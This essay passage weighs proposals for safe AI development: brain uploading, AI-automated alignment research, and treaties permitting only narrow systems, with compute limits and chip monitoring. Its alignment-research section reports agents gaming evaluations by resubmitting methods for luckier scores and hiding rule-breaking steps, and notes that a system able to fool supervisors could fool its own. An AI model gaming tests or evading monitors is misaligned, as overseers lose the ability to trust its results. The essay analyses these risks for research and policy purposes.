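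The machine would first have to copy the researchers accurately. A human brain has about 86 billion nerve cells and perhaps 100 trillion connections between them. The copy would also have to include the strength of each connection and the chemistry around it, because both affect what the brain does. Biologists published a nearly complete map of a tiny worm's 302 nerve cells in 1986, and nobody has yet reproduced all of the worm's behaviour from it.

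Nobody knows how much detail a faithful copy of a brain needs. In 2008, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that running a brain in real time would take about 10¹⁸ operations per second with a simple model of each nerve cell, or 10²² with a detailed electrical model. Running fifty people at 10,000 times normal speed would take 500,000 times as much. Even with the simple model, that is 5 × 10²³ operations per second, which would require roughly 500 million of the H100 chips Nvidia introduced in 2022. The detailed model would need 10,000 times as many. The genie would therefore have to invent far better computers as well as a scanner.

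The restriction on modelling minds makes the problem worse. Arbital's order is to scan brains and run them "with minimum simulation error", but some errors matter much more than others. Losing the memory of a holiday is harmless, while a slight loss of caution could ruin the project. A genie that can't model minds can't tell which errors are harmless. It has to treat every physical detail as potentially important, which requires more computing power, unless people can tell it which details matter, and they don't know.

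Testing would be difficult too. Since the genie is not allowed to simulate test brains, its first complete run would be of an actual person. She could answer questions and take tests, and the users could compare her with the original. That would reveal large faults but not ones that develop slowly. Suppose each upload has a one-in-1,000 chance per year, an invented figure, of developing a serious fault in judgement. Over a century, each has about a 10% chance, and it is more than 99% likely that at least one of the fifty goes wrong. The uploads could check each other's work and restore earlier copies, though they might miss a fault they all shared.

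The scans would be dangerous in themselves. Arbital's examples of existential catastrophes include a scan detailed enough to reveal how the brain's algorithms work, which rapidly leads to an AI that is built on those algorithms and has bad goals. The project would have to keep its scans secret from anyone who might use them to build such an AI.

Uploading would clearly be useful enough if it worked. It does badly on safety, because a system that can invent the scanner, the computers and probably some nanotechnology is extremely powerful. Forbidding the system to model minds removes only one kind of danger, so the builders would still need most of the alignment research they wanted the uploads to do.

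### Letting AI do the alignment research

A more direct plan is to have AI do that research. Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, argued in 2022 that this would take only "narrower" systems with human-level ability in the relevant fields. He expected these to be easier to align than general systems or systems much smarter than people. He also thought people would find it easier to judge alignment research than to produce it. Language models seemed suitable because they already contained a lot of information about human values and, before further training, did not pursue goals of their own. OpenAI admitted in its account of the plan that even the least capable system able to help might be too dangerous.

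But it's hard to say which fields are irrelevant to alignment research. Alignment researchers write and train AI systems, study how they might deceive people, and look for mistakes human supervisors are likely to make. A system that understood how an AI could get past its supervisors would also know how to get past its own.

By 2026 researchers could test how much of the work AI can do. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, used agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to correct ten known failures in small language models, including deception, flattery and obeying harmful requests in disguise. Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried each one for about 30 minutes on one chip. For each test, they scored a method by the share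 of the possible improvement it achieved:

share = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that rose from 0.6 to 0.8, for example, had made half of the possible improvement. To combine several tests, Chen and colleagues took the geometric mean of these shares. If a method made no improvement on one of the tests, it scored zero overall, so an agent couldn't succeed by concentrating on the easiest test.

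The best methods reduced all ten failures and also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

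The contest was unequal, as Chen and colleagues point out. The human researchers couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the AI result was the best of about 150 attempts, so it was partly due to luck. In a separate comparison, agents that started from a human idea did no better than those that chose their own direction.

The monitors caught cheating in about 2.4% of the 1,601 agent runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method hoping for a luckier score, and others hid a step that broke the rules. Supervisors who rely on such agents to make other systems honest would want to know how much cheating the monitors missed.

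Results were much worse when no test could measure success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers to agents that also used Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on using the model, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers reviewed the agents' papers and firmly rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

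The agents did all the engineering without help, and their first ideas were close to those of the original authors. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the design, the agents mostly added caveats. They also finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways.

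Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred approaches like their own. Still, the two experiments are consistent. The same model did well when people had already turned the problem into a set of scores, and badly when it had to decide what would count as an answer. Alignment research needs both kinds of work, and the second kind includes the hardest problems, such as supervising a system that knows more than its supervisors.

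Kirgis and colleagues' experiment also offers some support for Leike's claim that judging research is easier than producing it, since the researchers easily recognised weak papers. But they had spent months on the same questions, and nothing suggests that the agents were trying to fool them. The central problems of alignment are unsolved, so reviewers would have no finished work to compare with an AI's answer. Chen and colleagues cite an argument by Bowkis and others that automated research can be dangerous in this situation because people may not notice its errors. If agents learned to write convincing papers before they learned to write correct ones, improving them might therefore make the plan both more useful and less safe.

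Neither experiment tested the narrower systems that Leike had in mind. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol are general models, and these projects used their broad abilities to read research, write code and plan several days of work. Chen and colleagues restricted what their agents could do by limiting each training run, hiding some of the tests and having another copy of the model review the code. These may be good restraints on a general system, but Leike expected a narrower system to be safer because it would lack other abilities, and nobody seems to have built an alignment researcher that lacks them.

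## Agreeing to build only narrow systems

All four of those proposals require a restricted system to do something extraordinary, because other people remain free to build unrestricted ones. Governments could instead permit limited systems and forbid general ones. Yudkowsky objected on Arbital that humanity lacks the coordination to keep to one kind of AI "over the indefinite future".

Whether an agreement to build only narrow systems is likely to hold depends on how long it has to last. If it has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, it has about a 26% chance of collapsing within 30 years and a 63% chance within a century, so an indefinite agreement will almost certainly fail. An agreement that only has to last until researchers can build general AI safely has a reasonable chance of holding, if they manage that within a few decades.

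The agreement would also have to cover everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next competitor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

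### What an agreement would change

Under an effective agreement, a limited system would no longer have to prevent a catastrophe, because the agreement would already have dealt with the other AI projects. It would only have to provide some benefit, such as a cure for cancer, and stay limited.

An agreement to build only narrow systems makes it more important that those systems stay limited, because a permitted system that anyone can easily turn into a forbidden one undermines the agreement. AlphaFold would be hard to convert in this way, but a quantilizer would be easy. The agreement also needs a definition of "limited" that inspectors can apply to systems they didn't build.

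### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. His *Keep the Future Human* (2025) defines AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He would allow systems that lack at least one of these properties. For example, a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. A modest personal assistant can be general and autonomous without being highly intelligent, and a system that only answers questions can be general and intelligent without acting on its own.

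He would enforce this mainly through liability. Companies that build or run a system with all three properties would have to pay for any harm it does, even if nobody can prove they were careless. Their executives could sometimes face criminal charges. A company could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system lacks one of the properties or that people can reliably control it.

As a backstop, Aguirre proposes limits on computing, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. He would cap the total computing that goes into any AI output at 10²⁷ FLOP, more than anyone had used to train a model as of early 2025, and the speed of any system at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. He roughly estimates that OpenAI's o3 model needed about that speed to solve abstract puzzles as quickly as a person.

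This definition permits many systems that aren't narrow. Aguirre admits that greatly increasing any one property tends to increase the others, and that a very capable general system may be easy to turn into an agent. Narrowness doesn't guarantee safety either. He would probably put an expert system for virology under stricter rules even if it only answered questions.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

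Others would forbid only the most powerful systems. According to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the Future of Life Institute released its Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The signatories call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that people can do it safely and the public strongly supports doing it. They include Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, along with political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. The institute soon counted almost 65,000 signatures.

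*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) gives the institute's definition of superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. In an accompanying poll of Americans, 64% wanted nobody to develop it until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and only 5% supported the current unregulated development. The institute's president concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. This overstates the result, since people can dislike the lack of regulation without having a view about superintelligence.

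The statement is short and contains no test for inspectors to apply. Nobody can show that a system outperforms all humans at most tasks until the system has been built.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues at MIRI wrote their draft to stop development well before that point. They limit the computing used to train a new model because nobody can reliably predict what it will be able to do.

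| Training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exemptions |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an older model | Banned, with possible exemptions |

Anyone who owns more computing power than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips (worth about $500,000 in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP, so an unmonitored set of them would take about two years to reach 10²⁴.

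The draft allows narrow AI in two ways. A technical body could exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles from the limits, sometimes even above 10²⁴ FLOP. And although the draft restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer, it explicitly encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery and climate modelling, if it doesn't advance general cognitive abilities.

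People could also keep using the general models they already have. By mid-2025, companies had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many had published theirs for anyone to download. The draft therefore doesn't require anyone to withdraw these models.

### A legal definition of generality

The European Union's AI Act already defines general-purpose models, though it regulates rather than bans them. Bundesnetzagentur's *General-purpose AI models* quotes the definition, under which such a model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the European Commission suggests that a model probably qualifies if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video.

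Computing power alone doesn't determine whether a model counts as general-purpose. PYMNTS reports that a model trained only to transcribe speech doesn't, however much computing its training used. A smaller model can still qualify if it shows "significant generality", according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), but the Commission doesn't define that phrase. Companies therefore have to judge for themselves how general their models are.

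A second threshold, 10²⁵ FLOP, applies to general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. Aguirre objects that the Act does little about AGI, because it restricts what companies may offer in Europe but doesn't stop them from developing dangerous systems, and because it exempts military AI.

### Three systems under four rules

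The table applies each definition to a protein-structure model like AlphaFold, an agent that writes and tests software on its own, and a general language model with further training in medicine.

| Rule | Protein-structure model | Coding agent | General model fine-tuned for medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre | Ordinary liability, because it is narrow and passive | Strict liability if it is also highly general and capable | Ordinary liability if it only gives advice |
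| Statement on Superintelligence | Allowed | Allowed unless it outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks | Allowed on the same condition |
| Scher and colleagues | Allowed without approval at AlphaFold's size | Existing agents may keep running, but training a new model for one is subject to the limits | Needs approval above 10²² FLOP of further training, and an exemption above 10²³ |
| EU AI Act | Probably not general-purpose | Usually runs on a general-purpose model, whose provider has legal duties | Still general-purpose, but fine-tuning rarely creates a new provider |

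All of these proposals would easily allow AlphaFold. Aguirre estimates that training it took about 1/100,000 as much compute as training GPT-4, or roughly 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is one-fiftieth of the level at which Scher and colleagues would require approval. But a successor trained with 10,000 times as much compute would fall under their ban, and would need an exemption even if it could do nothing outside biology.

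The coding agent is the hardest case. It may look narrow to a customer who uses it only for programming, but its underlying model can usually also discuss medicine or plan a marketing campaign, and it could help with AI research. Scher and colleagues thought that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by running, so their draft concentrates on training. That judgement is much less secure now that AI laboratories rely on their models for so much programming and research.

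The medical model is still a general one, so a narrow label doesn't show that a model is narrow. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes its legal provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a hospital supplier could add nearly 10²⁵ FLOP without becoming the provider.

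These four rules limit how powerful general AI can be or attach conditions to it, but none would forbid a system just for being general. Yudkowsky's exception for systems trained only on biology comes much closer to permitting only narrow AI, but a rule that strict would take away general models that people already use every day.

### Why someone might cross the line

General systems offer a bigger reward than narrow ones. Aguirre notes that a company with a general system can try to enter every industry at once, and that AI companies hope to capture a significant share of the world's $100 trillion annual output by replacing human workers. In mathematics, general models have overtaken specialised ones, so a country that kept to narrow systems might fall behind in research too.

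Aguirre replies that the permitted tools would still support an enormous industry. He quotes the economist Michael Webb, who thought models of GPT-4's size could provide 20 or 30 years of "incredible economic growth" without anyone training larger ones. Even if that is true of the economy as a whole, a single company or army could still gain an advantage by cheating, so an agreement would need penalties.

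Scher and colleagues would reward countries for joining by letting only members own large numbers of AI chips. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, launch cyberattacks or military strikes on the facilities involved. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that states might attack each other over superintelligence even without an agreement, and that inspections and a process for settling disputes would make such attacks less likely. An attack on a nuclear-armed country could still start a war, which would be far worse than a violation that turned out to be harmless.

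Someone could also assemble a general system from permitted parts. Aguirre favours a version of this, in which people combine components that are each far from AGI into a system they can understand and control. The combined system could still be highly general and capable. His speed limit applies to the whole system of connected networks, so adding components wouldn't raise the limit.

Scher and colleagues' proposal offers less protection against developers finding better ways to combine and instruct existing models. It restricts ways of training general models, but its definition of the methods used to create frontier models excludes anything that doesn't change a model's parameters, such as prompting. The technical body could widen the restrictions to cover these methods.

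### Checking that people comply

Software is easy to copy and hide, so both plans rely on controlling chips. NVIDIA designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the advanced ones, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a type of machine that TSMC needs. Inspectors could watch these three companies much more easily than they could watch every programmer in the world.

Aguirre wants much of the checking built into the chips. For example, a chip that answers a coded message within two milliseconds can't be more than 300 kilometres from the sender, because no signal travels faster than light. He thinks the relevant chips already have the hardware for a first version of these controls. Scher and colleagues expect owners to find ways around today's security features, so they would station inspectors at the monitored buildings. In some cases they would also connect chips with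 slower cables, since training currently needs much faster connections than running a finished model.

Better algorithms weaken any fixed limit on training compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, after a little over four years, someone could train the equivalent of a 10²⁴ FLOP model with only 10²² FLOP and would no longer need approval. A sudden breakthrough, or an approach to AI that needs few specialised chips, could make this happen much faster.

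This is why the draft also restricts research. Scher and colleagues think these restrictions are feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and governments could interview them and protect whistleblowers. They accept that governments could abuse such powers, but argue that an unrestricted race threatens freedom more because it could leave one to ten people in control of an obedient superintelligence. That comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is fairly close. If it is a century away, people would live under the research controls for a long time before getting the benefit.

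### The cost of waiting

An agreement would delay some medicines and other inventions that only general AI could produce soon. Aguirre calls this "a real cost" but argues that humanity can build AGI later if it proves safe but may not be able to undo a disaster. He adds that nearly everyone would still enjoy the benefits eventually. That claim is hard to accept if the delay lasts several decades, since many people alive today would die before it ended.

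The disagreement depends largely on how likely general AI is to cause human extinction, as a rough calculation shows. Scher and colleagues base much of their case on a 10% chance, which is equivalent to 800 million expected deaths among the roughly 8 billion people alive. Suppose, very generously, that general AI would immediately prevent half of the world's 60 million or so deaths each year. Waiting would then mean 30 million preventable deaths a year, and it would take about 27 years for these to exceed 800 million. If the chance of extinction is only 1%, it would take less than three years for them to exceed the expected 80 million.

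The calculation overstates the case for the agreement by assuming that waiting removes the whole risk, and understates it by ignoring future generations. Each death that narrow medical systems prevent during the delay also reduces the number of deaths the delay causes.

### From a pledge to a treaty

Scher and colleagues wrote that in mid-2025 neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to stop developing AI. The Statement on Superintelligence shows that many prominent people would support a ban, but it doesn't commit any government to one.

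In May 2026, MIRI outlined how the two countries might gradually reach such an agreement. They would start by promising not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure such as power grids, and each would track the AI chips on its own territory. Next they would set up secure communication between senior officials and warn each other before major training runs. Only then would they negotiate limits that each could verify, and invite other countries to join. MIRI argues that governments often appear unwilling to adopt a policy until a crisis or public pressure suddenly changes their minds.

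Yudkowsky's call for a worldwide halt suggests that he now considers coordination at least worth attempting. But under a gradual approach, more chips spread around the world while governments build trust, and secret facilities become more likely. Scher and colleagues also chose their limits with the algorithms of mid-2025 in mind. If computing needs keep falling to a third of the previous year's level, a treaty that took effect in mid-2027 would need limits one-ninth as high to be equally strict.
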